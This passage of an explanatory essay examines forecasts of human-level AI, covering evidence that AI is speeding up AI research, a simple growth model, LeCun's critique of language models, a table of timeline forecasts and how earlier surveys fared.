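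The model leaves out better algorithms, which would raise all these figures. It also assumes that progress depends on growth in compute, but progress could be faster or slower than that growth implies.

### AI as a new source of research

AI that does AI research could keep progress fast after spending slows. METR guesses that AI itself accounts for about 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, though it stresses that this figure is very uncertain. If the pace has doubled, half of current progress comes from the acceleration, so AI would account for 40% of all current progress. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration.

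Naam cites a different explanation by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. The two explanations conflict less than they appear to, because companies also spend money on staff, data, computing for experiments and AI assistance.

Researchers' impressions of how much AI speeds up their work vary widely. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees said the best internal model made them about twelve times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered this very weak evidence. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. A researcher whose team was twelve times as productive with these tools should be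 willing to give up more than 90%. The two companies use different models, and losing colleagues has other drawbacks, but OpenAI's question seems much harder to answer carelessly.

A big speed-up on some tasks can also speed up research as a whole only a little. If AI did half of a researcher's work instantly and none of the rest, research would go only twice as fast. OpenAI's agents succeed 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports METR's view that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important stages of training. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning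 threshold for automated research by July.

The pace of progress could double without continuing to rise. In the equation Davidson used, technology *A* improves at the rate δ*LA*^φ, where *L* is the number of researchers. If AI does all the research and the effective number of researchers grows in proportion to *A*, the percentage growth rate of *A* is proportional to *A*^φ. Progress then keeps accelerating if φ is above zero.

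But if people or slow experiments still limit the work, effective research might grow only as *A*^*s*, with *s* below 1. The growth rate is then proportional to *A*^(φ + *s* − 1), and progress accelerates only if φ + *s* is above 1. If φ is 0.3, research speeds up by itself under complete automation (*s* = 1). At *s* = 0.5, AI speeds up research for a while, but the remaining problems get harder more quickly than AI's help improves.

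A measured speed-up of 1.9 is compatible with both cases, because it shows the current pace but not *s* or φ. Cunningham and colleagues (2026) conclude that the feedback isn't yet self-sustaining. That fits the companies' own reports, in which people still direct the research. This could change quickly if agents take over the tasks that now limit the research.

At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day in October, which would come to about $600,000 over 250 working days. If that use kept growing at 62% a month for a year, it would reach nearly $800,000 a day for the median researcher. Coding agents need the same chips and electricity as training runs, so a shortage of either would hold back both.

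### An idea that more input won't supply

Yann LeCun, whose convolutional networks were the basis for AlexNet, argues that large language models won't reach human-level intelligence however much computing power and text they get. He thinks they lack a model of how the physical world behaves, which an intelligent system needs to predict the effects of its actions and plan.

In one argument, he compares the data that children and machines learn from. In 2024 he calculated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry about 20 megabytes a second, the child has taken in roughly 10¹⁵ bytes, about fifty times as much as the text used to train a large language model. Most of what a child learns about the world isn't written down anywhere, so he thinks more text can't make up the difference.

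The calculation counts signals rather than useful information. Much of what the eye receives each second is nearly identical to what it received the second before. People who are blind from birth receive no visual data and are as intelligent as anyone else, which suggests that intelligence doesn't depend on the amount of it. But unlike a model trained on text, they learn by moving and touching things.

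Defenders of the present methods can also point out that reasoning models, which are still language models, sped up progress just as training text was getting scarcer, and that developers now train models on images and video as well. But the gains have been largest where a program can check the answer, and robots remain poor at housework, which is roughly what we would expect if LeCun is right.

If he is right, compute could keep growing for years without producing human-level AI. The length of the delay would depend on how soon somebody found the missing idea. Brooks thinks new research ideas usually need ten to twenty years to produce a solid laboratory demonstration. But the idea may already be several years old, just as convolutional networks existed long before AlexNet. LeCun is working on an alternative, and he doesn't think the wait must last centuries.

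### What current forecasts assume

Forecasts of human-level AI differ by decades, and few of them say how fast the inputs will grow.

| Forecast | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, original 2025 scenario | AI completes coding tasks that take a person over a year | End of 2027 |
| Metaculus forecasters, February 2026 | AI passes a four-part test that includes robotics | Even odds by 2033 |
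| AI researchers, AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | Even odds by 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical job | Median of 2050, if before 2100 |

The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, has the earliest date because its *AI 2027* scenario assumes that AI takes over AI research and speeds it up. The project has since revised its forecasts. Mowshowitz thinks METR's findings put Anthropic several months ahead of the original scenario, while Naam says the scenario overestimated, by more than a hundredfold, the length of real research tasks AI can complete. They are comparing different parts of the scenario, and research could speed up as predicted even if agents still need frequent help from people.

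Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked panelists when most of the panel would agree that such AI exists, and limited its cost to five times that of human labour. In both this survey and the one by AI Impacts, respondents made their own assumptions about how the inputs will grow. A median of 2050 could therefore come from people who expect a chip shortage or from people who agree with LeCun. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters did predict growth in training compute, but some of those predictions have already proved wrong, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. Someone who underestimates an input will probably also predict too late a date for AI's arrival.

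The 2023 survey also shows the wording effect that Hanson pointed out. The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2047, but only a 20% chance that they could do every occupation by 2079. These answers are hard to reconcile, because an occupation is made up of tasks.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

In 2016, AI Impacts asked researchers when AI would reach 32 specific milestones. Scott Alexander checked their answers in 2023 in *Through a Glass Darkly*. The forecasts looked excellent, as six milestones came earlier than the median forecast and six came later or were overdue. The researchers had correctly expected AI to write a good high-school history essay in 2023.

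When AI Impacts repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, the forecasts were much less accurate. Nine milestones came earlier than forecast and none came later. The researchers surveyed had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening as early as they did. Some had already happened before the survey. For example, a program had beaten leading poker players in 2019, but the researchers expected this to happen in 2027. Three months after the survey, ChatGPT reached five of the milestones, which the researchers had expected to take four to ten years.

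Alexander's explanation is that people give a number of years that sounds reasonable for how hard a task seems, whatever year it is. If they had done only that, every forecast date would have moved six years later between the surveys, while keeping to their original dates would have meant no shift at all. The median shift was three years. The researchers of 2016 may therefore have been right by luck when they said "about seven years".

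Metaculus is a website where anyone can make forecasts, which it scores once the answers are known. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 of its resolved questions, 56 of them about AI. The site's combined forecasts beat Laplace's rule of succession by 1.25 points on all questions but by only 0.88 on those about AI. AI may be harder to forecast than other subjects, or the AI questions on the site may just have been harder.

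Researchers' forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive have changed mainly in response to visible results. The median forecast was 2061 in 2016 and about 2060 in 2022, even though for more than a decade training compute had been growing faster than chips were improving. In 2023, with ChatGPT in wide use, the median was 2047.
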